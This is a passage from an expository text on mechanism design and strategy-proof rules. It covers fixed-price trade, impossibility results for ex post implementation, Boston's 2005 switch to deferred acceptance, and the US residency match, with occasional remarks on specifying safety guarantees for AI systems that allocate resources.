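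At any posted price p, the average gain is p(1 − p)/2, which is highest at p = 1/2. Not relying on the traders' beliefs reduces the share of the possible gain achieved from 84% to 75%. The AI still has to know something about the traders' values to choose a good price. At a price of 0.9, honesty is still a dominant strategy, but the rule achieves only 27% of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that a fixed price can achieve at least half the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

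How much of the gains from trade belief-independence sacrifices also depends on how strictly the budget has to balance. Suppose Ana and Ben trade when v − c is at least 1/4, with Ben paying c + 1/4 and Ana receiving v − 1/4. Neither can affect their own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The AI's operator keeps 1/2 − (v − c) from each trade, which averages zero because v − c averages 1/2 across trades. This rule achieves the full 9/64 without using either trader's beliefs about the other, but the operator must know how values are distributed and be able to lose up to 1/2 on a single trade.

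It also invites fraud. If Ana and Ben agree to report a cost of 0 and a value of 1, he pays 0.25, she receives 0.75, and they split the 0.5 that the operator adds. Under a posted price the operator adds nothing, so they have no money to split. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extends the posted-price theorem to trade in several goods, for rules that don't use chance. The paper reaches a similar result when it replaces the balanced budget with protection against collusion and a condition that rules out free money.

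*Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) shows that a dominant-strategy rule can beat every posted price if it may collect more from the buyer than it pays the seller. Someone has to receive this surplus, and a recipient who also designs the rule has a reason to restrict trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a profit-seeking broker would arrange a trade only when the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/2. This eliminates half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker takes half of what remains.

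These losses are largest when two people can trade only with each other. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, studied how the best trading rules approach full efficiency as more traders join. A guarantee therefore sacrifices much less efficiency for an AI that matches thousands of interchangeable buyers and sellers than for one that settles deals between two people.

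### When people know things that matter to each other

Ben learns nothing from Ana's cost about how useful the generator would be to him. In other decisions, people face a shared hazard, and each person knows only part of the truth about it.

Suppose a storm may have damaged a power line between Ana's district and Ben's, and an AI must either keep it running or shut it down. An instrument in Ana's district gives a reading a, and one in Ben's gives a reading b. Both readings are between −1 and 1, and higher numbers are better news. Keeping the line running is worth a + b/2 to Ana and b + a/2 to Ben, and shutting it down is worth zero to both. These payoffs come from *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023).

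Requiring a dominant strategy is too demanding here. If Ana's reading is 0.2, running the line is worth 0.7 to her when Ben's reading is 1, and −0.3 when it is −1. The AI sees only Ben's report, which may be false. If Ana's report can affect the decision, her best report may depend on Ben's actual reading, which neither she nor the AI has seen. Charging her for one of the decisions only changes the readings at which this problem occurs.

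Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, work out how much shared information is compatible with such a guarantee. They consider an auction with two bidders, each of whom values the object at their own signal plus β times the other's signal. Signals can be 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. For the auction to separate two neighbouring signals, the price must be low enough that a bidder with the higher signal wants the object when the other bidder's true signal is 0, and high enough that a bidder with the lower signal refuses it when the other's true signal is 1. This is possible only if β is at most 1/K, which is 0.1 when there are 11 possible signals. Above that limit, a bidder's report can't affect their chance of winning.

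Without payments, even an ex post guarantee, which assumes the others are honest, is possible in the power line example only if the AI always makes the same decision. Suppose Ana's reading is −0.2. Ben wants to keep the line running whether his own reading is 0.3 or 0.6, so the AI must make the same decision in both cases. Otherwise, he would report whichever number kept the line running. But Ana wants a shutdown in the first case and not in the second. Feng and colleagues connect such pairs of cases until they cover every combination of readings, which shows that the decision can never change.

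Payments solve this version of the problem. Whenever the line runs, the AI pays each district half of the other's reading, or collects that amount if the reading is negative. Running the line is then worth a + b to each district, so both want the AI to run it exactly when a + b is positive. With readings of −0.2 and 0.6, Ana receives 0.3, Ben pays 0.1, and each ends up with 0.4. An outsider again has to cover the difference of 0.2.

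### Several readings each

Ana may know both how badly the line is cracked and how long her hospital's fuel will last. Jehiel and colleagues proved in 2006 that, even with payments, only constant rules are ex post incentive compatible when each person has two or more such signals. The theorem holds for generic valuations, meaning all but a negligible set of the ways values could depend on signals.

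The proof concerns the border between the combinations of readings for which the AI runs the line and those for which it shuts the line down. The letters a and b now stand for whole lists of readings, and v₁ and v₂ for what running the line is worth to Ana and Ben.

1. Fix Ben's readings. Ana's payment can depend on her report only through the decision, or she would choose the cheaper of two reports that led to the same decision. She therefore faces a single price for running the line, and v₁ equals that price everywhere on the border.
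2. Ben likewise faces a price p₂(a) that depends only on Ana's readings, and v₂ equals that price on the border.
3. Move Ana's readings along the border while Ben's stay fixed. Neither v₁ nor v₂ − p₂ changes. The two expressions must therefore make the same trade-off between Ana's readings, for example between a deeper crack and an emptier fuel tank. In symbols, ∇ₐv₁(a, b) is parallel to ∇ₐ[v₂(a, b) − p₂(a)], where ∇ₐ lists the rates of change with respect to each of Ana's readings.
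4. Now fix Ana's readings and move Ben's along the border. Because he has at least two readings, he can move along it continuously, and step 3 has to hold at every point. The trade-offs usually change along the way, perhaps because a crack matters more in the high winds that Ben's instruments show. But p₂ can't change with Ben's readings, so one set of rates has to satisfy infinitely many equations. For nearly all valuations, no set does.

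If each person has only one reading, there is no trade-off to match, and useful rules can exist.

The theorem covers deterministic rules and continuous signals. It also assumes that at least two people care about the choice between any two outcomes. The original proof needs utility to be linear in money, but *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions* (Hashimoto, 2008) removed that condition.

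Knowing people's beliefs almost exactly doesn't help either. In *Locally Robust Implementation and its Limits*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2010) require honesty to be best only for beliefs close to an assumed one, and still find that generically only constant rules qualify. The condition behind step 3 is an equality, so small doubts about beliefs force it to hold in every case, as in the work of Lopomo and colleagues. Some other conditions for honesty are inequalities, which can hold on average even if they fail in a few cases.

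This theorem restricts a possible safety guarantee more than any of the others. The AI has to ignore everything the districts know and either always run the line or always shut it down. Always shutting it down would satisfy a specification that mentioned only fires, but not one that also required the AI to keep a hospital supplied whenever the line was sound. The AI could still act on its own instruments, since the theorem restricts only its use of information from people with a stake in the decision.

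### Where useful rules survive

Good rules exist when each person's value is the sum of two parts, one that depends on their own signals and one that depends on the others'. The AI can charge Ana for the part that comes from Ben's readings, so that she cares only about the part that comes from her own, and then use VCG. The resulting rule responds to everyone's information, though it may not make the efficient decision. Such sums are exceptions in the mathematical sense but may be a reasonable approximation when the signals barely interact.

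The theorem also leaves out private goods. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, considers an auction in which each bidder has several signals that matter to the others. A losing bidder doesn't care whether a rival wins or the seller keeps the object, so the theorem's assumption that two people care about every choice fails. Bikhchandani constructs an ex post incentive compatible auction, provided that a bidder's signals affect their own value at least as much as anyone else's. The auction sells the object only to the bidder with the highest value, and doesn't sell it when the top two values are close. If the AI used this rule to assign a repair crew, it would sometimes leave the crew at the depot when two districts needed it about equally.

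Coarse information can help too. If each district had only a warning light instead of a precise reading, Feng and colleagues' argument about connected cases could fail. The people reporting must have only the coarse information, because people with precise information can still act on it when asked for rounded reports.

Another approach is to require only that each person's strategy be best given what the mechanism itself reveals. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which this weaker requirement avoids the impossibility. The guarantee then depends partly on how much the AI discloses about other people's reports.

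In their 2010 paper, Jehiel and colleagues instead recommend working with social choice correspondences and letting the outcome depend slightly on beliefs, as in the earlier example of the two dialysis contracts. They cite work by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Stephen Morris in which, for some classes of valuations, a planner can get close to the best outcome whatever people believe. Engineers could use this approach for the power line if their specification accepted both decisions in borderline cases. They would still have to prove that beliefs could not change the decision in any other case.

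## Boston school choice

A public school district can't sell places at its most popular schools, so it can't use payments to get families to report their preferences truthfully. It can still have a strategy-proof rule, because each family cares mainly about its own child's school. This restricts the preferences families can have, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, just as it doesn't apply to the uniform rule.

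Boston adopted a strategy-proof rule in 2005, after years in which families had to guess how popular each school would be before they could safely rank it. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), who advised the city and analysed its records of families' applications, describe how the change came about in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*.

### The rule Boston used until 2005

In *The Boston Public School Match*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues trace Boston's school choice system to 1974, when a federal judge ordered the city to bus children to achieve racial balance. In 1987 an appeals court allowed the city to assign children by family choice, and in 1999 the city stopped using race. From then until 2005, it used a rule that economists call the Boston mechanism.

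Families ranked up to five schools, and each school had a priority order. Children with a guaranteed place came first, followed by those with a sibling at the school. For half of the seats, children who lived within walking distance came next. A lottery broke ties.

In the first round, each school considered only the children who had ranked it first and admitted them in priority order until it was full. These admissions were final. In the second round, schools with seats left considered the unplaced children who had ranked them second, and so on down the lists.

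Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give an example with six students and four schools.

| School | Seats | Priority order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5, 1, 2, 3, then the others |
| B | 2 | 5, 6, 3, then the others |
| C | 1 | 4, 5, 6, then the others |
| D | 1 | 5, 6, then the others |

Students 1, 2 and 3 rank A first, and Student 3 ranks B second. Student 4 ranks C first. Students 5 and 6 rank C first, then A, B and D.

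In the first round, A admits Students 1 and 2, and C admits Student 4. In the second round, B admits Student 3, and Students 5 and 6 apply to A, which is already full. In the third round, Students 5 and 6 compete for the last seat at B, which goes to Student 5. Student 6 gets a seat at D in the fourth round.

Student 5 had the highest priority at school A but lost the seat because she honestly ranked A second. If she had ranked A first, she would have gotten in.

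### Deferred acceptance

In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a better procedure called deferred acceptance. Students again apply to their first choices, but each school holds its highest-priority applicants only provisionally and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choices. Each school then compares the new applicants with the students it is holding, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others. When no school rejects any more students, the provisional places become final.

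With the same six students, A first holds Students 1 and 2, and C holds Student 4. In the second round, Student 3 applies to B, while Students 5 and 6 apply to A. A keeps Students 5 and 1 and rejects Students 2 and 6. Student 6 then gets the second seat at B. The example doesn't include Student 2's later choices, but B and C are full of students with higher priority there, so Student 2 gets D if she lists it.

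| Student | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A | D |
| 3 | B | B |
| 4 | C | C |
| 5 | B | A |
| 6 | D | B |

Student 5 now gets A by telling the truth, and Student 2 gives it up.

Under deferred acceptance, a rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances elsewhere, because her priority at a school is the same whether she applies in the first round or the fourth. This suggests that she can safely rank schools in her true order of preference, but it doesn't prove it, because a lie might still help her by changing which other students get rejected. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that lying can't help her, and Alvin Roth did so in 1982.

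A short proof uses stable assignments, in which no student would rather be at a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable assignment, because a school rejects a student only when it is full of students with higher priority, and later replaces them only with students who have even higher priority. The proof also uses Roth's theorem that, for any given set of lists, the same students go without a place in every stable assignment.

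1. Suppose an honest list gets a student into B, but a false list would get her into A, which she prefers. Then a list naming only A would also work. The assignment that the false list produced is still stable if she lists only A, because she has the one school on her list. Since she has a place in one stable assignment, she has a place in all of them, and it can only be at A.
2. Now suppose she cuts off her honest list just above B. Every school on the shortened list rejects her, as it did before, so she ends up without a place. School A is full of students with higher priority, so this assignment is also stable if she lists only A. By Roth's theorem, a list naming only A therefore leaves her without a place.
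3. Steps 1 and 2 contradict each other, so no false list can get her a school she prefers.

The argument holds whatever lists the other students submit, so honesty is a dominant strategy for students. It does not extend to schools, which could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences if they chose their own students. In Boston, however, the central administration set the schools' priorities.

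### How families used the old rule

Many parents in Boston understood the Boston mechanism well. At an introductory meeting in 2003, the West Zone Parents Group, which met to discuss school choice, recommended that parents either put a less popular school first or put a popular school first and a "safe" one second. The school department gave similar advice in its 2004 guide, telling parents who wanted a better chance at their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools."

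When the economists first met school officials in October 2003, the officials doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every family nearby ranked it first. The officials said of course not, because you couldn't get into the Lyndon without priority.

The officials then supplied data, and the economists focused on applications for 2001–02. They couldn't observe families' true preferences, so they looked for a ranking that would be a mistake whatever a family wanted. If more children rank a school first than it has seats, it fills up in the first round, and ranking it second is useless. All the schools in the table were oversubscribed in this sense.

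| School | Seats | Ranked it first | Ranked it second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyndon | 50 | 151 | 45 |
| Quincy | 112 | 187 | 35 |
| Young Achievers | 38 | 132 | 79 |
| Timilty (middle school) | 263 | 618 | 536 |

The steep drops at the Lyndon and the Quincy suggest that many parents knew not to waste a second choice. At the other elementary schools in the Lyndon's zone, the numbers fell only from 839 to 655. Location could explain some of the difference, since parents who live near a good school may like it best and have no reason to rank it second. But in a revised version of the paper, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked at all elementary schools over four years and found that the drop was larger at schools that had been more oversubscribed the year before.

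The Young Achievers and Timilty schools took children from the whole city and gave no priority to neighbours. More parents wasted their second choice on such schools than on schools with neighbourhood priority, perhaps because these parents had no neighbourhood group to warn them.

Among elementary applicants, 391 ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second and had no priority at the first. Of these, 38% got their first choice and 29%, or 115 children, got none of their choices, compared with 6% of all elementary applicants. The district sent children who got none of their choices to the nearest school with space, which usually had lower test scores than the schools they had asked for. Some of the 115 families may have knowingly taken this risk with a private school as a backup, but 66 of the children stayed in the public system.

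Only 4 of the 115 would have gotten a place at a school on their list by deleting just their wasted second choice. Another 51 could have gotten one by deleting their first choice, but they would have had to give up their chance at that school, and some may have thought that chance was worth the risk.

The district could report that 78% of elementary applicants got the school they listed first. This figure made the system look more successful than it was, because some parents had avoided listing the schools they wanted. One parent told a public hearing that he had to advise callers, "don't make your first choice your first choice." This is the problem that Lucas described, here affecting a performance measure.

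### How the School Committee chose

After a 2003 *Boston Globe* story about the mechanism's flaws, the School Committee, which governs the public schools, ordered a review of student assignment. The economists proposed two strategy-proof replacements, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. A community task force recommended top trading cycles.

Top trading cycles in effect lets students trade their priorities. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. The arrows always form at least one loop. Every student in a loop gets a seat at the school she points to and leaves, and the procedure repeats with those who remain.

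Suppose schools X and Y have one seat each. Ana has a brother at X but prefers Y, and Ben has a sister at Y but prefers X. Chloe lives within walking distance of X, wants to attend it, and has higher priority there than Ben.

Under deferred acceptance, Chloe's application displaces Ben from X. Ben then applies to Y and displaces Ana, who applies to X and displaces Chloe. Ana ends up at X and Ben at Y, although both would rather swap, and Chloe is left without a seat. Top trading cycles lets Ana and Ben swap. Chloe still has no seat, but now Ben has one at X, where his priority is lower than hers.

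The economists told the Committee that the choice depended on whether anyone would object to families trading priorities. At first it seemed that nobody would. But Thomas Payzant, the superintendent, argued that sibling priority belonged to a particular school and that families shouldn't trade it away. He also thought top trading cycles would be harder to explain, and that parents might suspect they still had to rank schools strategically. Both rules are strategy-proof, so the choice between them depended on what the city thought priorities were for.

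Payzant recommended deferred acceptance in May 2005. He wrote that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategize badly or not at all. The district also expected more reliable information about which schools parents really wanted.

One worry was that parents might not believe they could now rank schools honestly. Some new doctors misreport their preferences under a similar rule, and Boston parents were used to the old one. The economists therefore ran both new rules on the lists that families had submitted under the old rule. In their simulations, the share of elementary applicants who got their first listed choice was 77.9% under the Boston mechanism, 73.7% under deferred acceptance and 74.1% under top trading cycles. The share who got one of their top three was about the same under all three. The switch would therefore do little harm even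 if nobody changed their behaviour. Engineers who replace an AI system's policy could run the same kind of check, since people may keep acting as if the old policy were in place for some time.

On 20 July 2005, the Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance.

### Did the old rule favour sophisticated families?

Pathak and Sönmez (2008) examined Payzant's fairness argument mathematically in *Leveling the Playing Field*. In their model, sincere families report their true preferences, and sophisticated families submit the list that is best for them given everyone else's lists. Under the Boston mechanism, a sophisticated family puts the best school it can get at the top of its list, so it is considered before every sincere family that ranks the school second, even those with higher priority there. In the equilibrium that is best for them, sophisticated families do at least as well as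 they would under deferred acceptance. This may help explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group spoke against the change at the public hearing.

The theorem assumes that each school has a strict priority order that families can take into account. In Boston, many children had the same priority, and a lottery broke the ties after they applied. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2018) show in *Playing on a Level Field* that this can reverse the result.

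In one example, two schools have one seat each, and a lottery decides who gets in if too many children apply. Four families, with one child each, value the first school at 4. Two are sincere and don't want the second school at all. The other two are sophisticated and value the second school at 3. Under the Boston mechanism, the sophisticated families avoid the competition for the first school by ranking the second school first. Under deferred acceptance, they can rank the first school first and still compete for the second if they don't get in.

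| Average value to each child | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere family | 2 | 1 |
| Sophisticated family | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The sincere children do better under the old rule, the Boston mechanism, because it deters rivals from competing with them. Babaioff and colleagues prove that in large random markets, whichever rule is used, a substantial share of both sincere and sophisticated students would prefer the other rule. They also find that being sincere can itself be an advantage under the Boston mechanism, provided that other students know who is sincere and avoid competing with them.

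Studies of real cities also disagree. Those that Babaioff and colleagues review include one from Cambridge, Massachusetts, which found that both kinds of family did better under the Boston mechanism, and one from Amsterdam, which found that students did better under deferred acceptance.

Payzant's argument therefore can't rest on the claim that sincere families always get better schools under deferred acceptance, but a narrower version holds. A family that knows nothing about other applicants can do as well for itself under deferred acceptance as the best-informed family could in its place. Under the Boston mechanism, parents had to find out which schools were popular, and because their parents didn't know this, some children ended up in schools they hadn't listed.

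### What strategy-proofness costs

Deferred acceptance can prevent swaps that would benefit both students, as it does with Ana and Ben. Their swap would override Chloe's priority as a neighbour. But if Chloe ranked above Ben at X only because she had a better lottery number, the swap would violate no real priority, and deferred acceptance would still prevent it.

The district can't fix this by adding a round of swaps. *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) proves that, however the lottery breaks ties, no strategy-proof rule can improve on deferred acceptance for some students without making others worse off.

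To see why, suppose another rule never gives anyone a worse school than deferred acceptance does, and in one case gives Ana Y, which she prefers, instead of X. If Ana lists only Y, deferred acceptance gives her nothing, because otherwise she could have gained by lying when she preferred Y to X. The other rule must place exactly the same students as deferred acceptance. It can't drop anyone, and it can't fill an extra seat, because deferred acceptance leaves a seat free only if no unplaced student wants it and no placed student would prefer it. So it also gives Ana nothing when she lists only Y. But if Y is the only school she really wants, the other rule rewards her for lying, because she can get Y by submitting her original, longer list.

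Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues measured the loss in New York, which had introduced deferred acceptance for high schools in 2003–04. Using eighth-graders' lists from 2006–07, they calculated that about 1,500 students, or 1.9%, could have moved to a school they preferred without hurting any other student or violating a school's actual ranking. This loss comes from requiring strategy-proofness. Another 4,300, or 5.5%, could have gained if the city had also overridden the schools' rankings. That second loss comes from requiring stability, since top trading cycles is strategy-proof and allows such trades. In Boston, both losses were negligible.

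The estimates assume that students would submit the same lists under a rule that rewarded lying. If they didn't, a rule designed to capture the 1.9% might capture much less. For a district that has seen parents misreport their preferences under the Boston mechanism, 1.9% seems fairly little to give up for strategy-proofness.

### What the guarantee left open

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes that students can list every school they would accept. New York allowed only 12. Between 72% and 80% of applicants listed fewer than that, so the limit didn't affect them. But a student who liked 20 schools had to leave out 8, and if she listed only the most popular ones, she might get nothing. She still had no reason to misrank the 12 she chose. Boston's old limit of five had caused the same problem, and in 2005 Payzant told parents to list as many schools as possible, ideally more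 than six.

The guarantee also took each child's priorities as given. Boston counted a child as a neighbour within a mile of an elementary school, a mile and a half of a middle school or two miles of a high school. Deferred acceptance removes the advantage of ranking schools strategically, but a family with enough money could still gain priority by moving closer to a school, because housing choices lie outside the mechanism's message space.

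Families could also leave the public schools, and about 14% of the elementary applicants for 2001–02 did. The share was much higher among those who got none of their choices. A strategy-proof rule gives a family the best place it can get by ranking schools, but the family may still prefer a private school or another town.

The most instructive failure was Boston's priority for neighbours, which applied to half of each school's seats. The other half were open to everyone on equal terms. How much the priority helped neighbours depended on which half the algorithm filled first.

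Suppose 100 neighbours and 100 children from farther away apply for 100 seats, half of them reserved for neighbours, with lottery numbers spread evenly between the two groups. If the algorithm fills the reserved seats first, they go to the 50 neighbours with the best numbers. The remaining neighbours all have poor numbers, so the 50 open seats go to children from farther away. If it fills the open seats first, each group gets 25 of them, and the reserved seats then go to 50 more neighbours.

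| Rule | Neighbours admitted | Others admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No priority for neighbours | 50 | 50 |
| Reserved seats filled first | 50 | 50 |
| Open seats filled first | 75 | 25 |

Boston's algorithm placed neighbours in the reserved seats first, so neighbourhood priority had much less effect than people assumed. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013) calculated in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* that reversing the order would have moved the outcome almost three-quarters of the way from no neighbourhood priority to priority for every seat. Boston abandoned the priority in 2013, once this became clear. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020) found in *Reversing Reserves* that people often overlook the order in which a system fills reserved seats.

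Honest ranking was a dominant strategy whichever half of the seats was filled first, so a proof of strategy-proofness couldn't have revealed the error. Engineers who want an AI system to protect a particular group would likewise have to check both people's incentives to report honestly and the outcomes that honest reports produce.

Since the 2014–15 school year, Boston has used a home-based plan for elementary and middle schools instead of its three large zones. Each family ranks schools from its own list, which depends on its address and the quality ratings of nearby schools. The city kept deferred acceptance, but the guarantee of strategy-proofness covers only how a family ranks the schools on its list. Two families who rank honestly can still have quite different schools to choose from if they live on different streets.

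The 2005 reform guaranteed that a family could not get a better place by misreporting its preferences. It didn't guarantee good schools, racial integration or equal results, and no method of ranking could have alone. In the six-student example, one of the six seats is at D, so if D is a bad school, changing the rule only changes which child goes there.

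## Matching new doctors to hospitals

In Boston, the city set each school's priorities, so only families could misreport their preferences. American hospitals rank new doctors themselves, so both sides can misreport. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) uses a version of deferred acceptance to assign graduating medical students to residencies, the hospital jobs in which they train as specialists. Its applicants are well educated, get plenty of advice and care a great deal about the result, so they should be more likely than most people to report honestly under a strategy-proof rule.

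### From early offers to a central match

Hospitals once competed for new doctors by making offers earlier than their rivals. Roth reports in *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match* (2003) that by the 1940s, hospitals were hiring students at the start of their third year of medical school, before anyone knew how good they were. A student with an offer from her second choice often had to answer before hearing from her first.

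In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold information about students until a set date. This stopped the race for early offers, but hospitals then competed by giving students less time to answer. Students had ten days in 1945, and by 1949 hospitals rejected even a 12-hour deadline as too long. Some hospitals sent an offer by telegram and then telephoned to demand an immediate reply.

A central match replaced this system for the internships of 1952. Its organisers first proposed to pair students and hospitals that ranked each other first, then students with first-choice hospitals that ranked them second, and so on. Under this rule, a student who ranked an unattainable hospital first could lose a place at his second choice, even if that hospital had ranked him first. Students objected, and the organisers switched to a rule equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals making the offers.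 Until 2005, Boston's school system had much the same flaw as the original proposal.

The new rule also produced stable assignments, in which no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. British regions that tried rules like the rejected American proposal abandoned them after applicants and hospitals learned to make private arrangements, while the regions with stable rules kept theirs.

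A central match can still collapse when the market changes. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 4* (2021), from a blog about medical training, recounts how the match for gastroenterology fellowships collapsed after a 1996 study suggested that the country had too many gastroenterologists.

### The redesign of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, many students came to believe that the residency match favoured hospitals and that applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. The NRMP commissioned a new algorithm, which Roth and Peranson describe in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999). In this algorithm, used since 1998, applicants make the offers. In a market without couples or other links between jobs, this gives every applicant the best place they could have in any stable assignment.

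About 4% of applicants took part as couples, who rank pairs of jobs so that they can live near each other. Couples can make a stable assignment impossible. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each have one place. Ana and Ben are a couple and will accept jobs only if Ana goes to North and Ben goes to South. Chloe would take either job but prefers North. North prefers Ana to Chloe, and South prefers Chloe to Ben.

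If the couple takes both jobs, Chloe and South would rather have each other. If Chloe goes to South, the couple takes neither job, leaving North with an empty place that Chloe would prefer. If Chloe goes to North, South is empty and North prefers Ana to Chloe, so the couple can take both jobs again.

The new algorithm follows chains like this one. When South drops Ben, the algorithm also withdraws Ana from North, and anyone North had rejected because of Ana gets another chance there. In the example these steps would repeat forever, so the software has to detect loops. Roth and Peranson found that loops were rarest when single applicants entered the algorithm before couples. In tests on real lists from earlier years, the algorithm always found a stable assignment.

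### For whom honesty is dominant

If no applicants apply as couples and no jobs are linked, ranking programs truthfully is a dominant strategy for every applicant, for the same reason as in Boston. The guarantee covers how an applicant ranks the programs that might take her, which in practice are the ones that interviewed her.

Couples take part in the real match, so even single applicants have no formal guarantee that honesty is best. The proof for Boston used the theorem that the same students go without a place in every stable assignment. Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, point out that this theorem can fail when couples take part, and that no algorithm can then always give applicants that guarantee.

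Hospitals have no such guarantee even without couples. Suppose North has two places and South has one. Ana prefers South and Ben prefers North, while North prefers Ana and South prefers Ben. Any stable rule must send Ben to North, which has room for him, and Ana to South. But if North lies by leaving Ben off its list, every stable rule sends Ben to South, which prefers him to Ana, and Ana to North. North therefore gets the doctor it prefers. *Conditions for Stability in Strategic Matching* (2021) restates Roth's general finding, stated for colleges, that a college can sometimes do better by lying than it would in the best stable assignment for colleges.

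Roth and Peranson used real lists to estimate how many people could profit from lying. They shortened every applicant's list to end just above the place the applicant had received. They then restored the lists of those who hadn't gained, and repeated this until everyone with a shortened list was better off. They did the same for programs.

| Match | Applicants who might gain, old rule | Applicants who might gain, new rule | Programs that might gain, new rule |
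|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 12 | 0 | 27 |
| 1993 | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| 1994 | 13 | 2 | 27 |
| 1995 | 16 | 2 | 36 |
| 1996 | 11 | 9 | 18 |

Each match had more than 20,000 applicants and over 3,000 programs. The counts of people who could gain by shortening their lists are upper limits, because some people in the final group gained only from others' shortened lists. Programs can also lie about how many places they have, but at most 32 could have gained from this in any of the five years under the new rule.

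The numbers are small because applicants interview at only a few programs. In simulated markets with random preferences, where 1,000 applicants each ranked all 1,000 jobs, over 90% of applicants could get different jobs in different stable assignments. When applicants ranked only 15 jobs in a market of more than 10,000, fewer than 0.1% could. The real lists might already have been strategic, but that objection doesn't apply to the simulations, because Roth and Peranson knew the simulated applicants' true preferences.

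When a proof about an AI system has exceptions that engineers can't remove, they could also measure how often the exceptions occur in real data and work out why. They would have to check again if behaviour changed, just as the results for the doctors' match would need rechecking if software made it easy for every doctor to interview at 200 hospitals.

### Do doctors report honestly?

Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools just after they had submitted their lists for the 2012 match. Of the 561 whose answers he analysed, 17% said their list did not reflect their true preferences, but only 5% said they had chosen it strategically. Most of the others in the 17% mentioned reasons such as family or location. Economists count those as preferences too, so these students may have been honest in that sense.

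Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this ambiguity by using money to set students' preferences. Shortly after the 2017 deadline, 1,714 medical students ranked five imaginary programs, knowing they would receive a gift card worth $7.50 to $50 depending on where they matched, or $5 if they didn't match. The researchers said they would use the NRMP's standard algorithm. Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for 50 places and had some chance at every program, so the best list ranked the programs by gift card value.

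Even so, 23% of the students submitted a different list. Most of them changed the order, and the rest left programs out. The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the honest students. The researchers had given students random test scores that affected their chances. Students with low scores misreported more often, which explains part of the gap in earnings. The misreporting rate was 28.6% in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14.0% in the second-highest.

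Distrust of the NRMP can't explain much of this, since 97% of the students trusted it to run the algorithm honestly. Students who had taken advice from its website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank the programs correctly, although they may also have differed in other ways. In this experiment, students who understood the strategy-proof rule still had an advantage over those who didn't, whereas Payzant had hoped that such a rule would level the playing field in Boston.

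In Israel, some of these mistakes are visible in the official records. Since 2014, applicants to graduate programs in psychology have used a form of deferred acceptance in which they can rank the same program twice, with and without a scholarship. The scholarships are prestigious and have no conditions, and some master's students receive up to 90,000 shekels (about $23,000) a year. An applicant who would accept a program without a scholarship should therefore rank the same program with a scholarship higher.

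Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that could reveal this mistake, as they report in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left out the funded one. The organisers had told applicants in every email that lying could only hurt them, and had promised to keep the lists secret. In a survey after the first match, 18% of respondents still thought there was an advantage in ranking programs where they had a better chance. The true rate of misreporting may be higher than 19.5%, because the records can't show whether someone put the wrong program first.

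### How much the mistakes matter

Many of these mistakes probably did no harm, because the applicant would not have won a funded place anyway. The Israeli match awarded only 60 funded places in the two years, and applicants whom no program would accept were twice as likely to misreport in this way.

Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, found a similar pattern in Australian college admissions. A fair number of applicants submitted lists that were clearly worse than honest ones, but most of these mistakes didn't affect the applicant's result. In *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (2023), they showed theoretically that almost everyone in a large market could misreport and the outcome would still be close to the stable assignment, provided that people avoid mistakes that make their own results much worse. A survey of this research, *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025),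 concludes that mistakes are common but rarely change students' assignments.

That is reassuring for a safety property that concerns only the final assignment, but less so if someone plans to use the lists for another purpose. Suppose a student leaves the best hospital off her list because she thinks she has no chance there. Her list works as well as an honest one until the hospital triples its intake, when she may miss out on a place. *Allocating Students to Schools* likewise warns that people would probably change their lists if a reform put better schools within their reach. An AI that learned preferences from the Israeli lists might wrongly conclude that about a fifth of these applicants would prefer not to have a scholarship.

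The argument also assumes that people know roughly which programs they cannot get into. In the gift card experiment, every student had some chance at every program, and misreporting cost even low-scoring students money on average.

### Making honesty obvious

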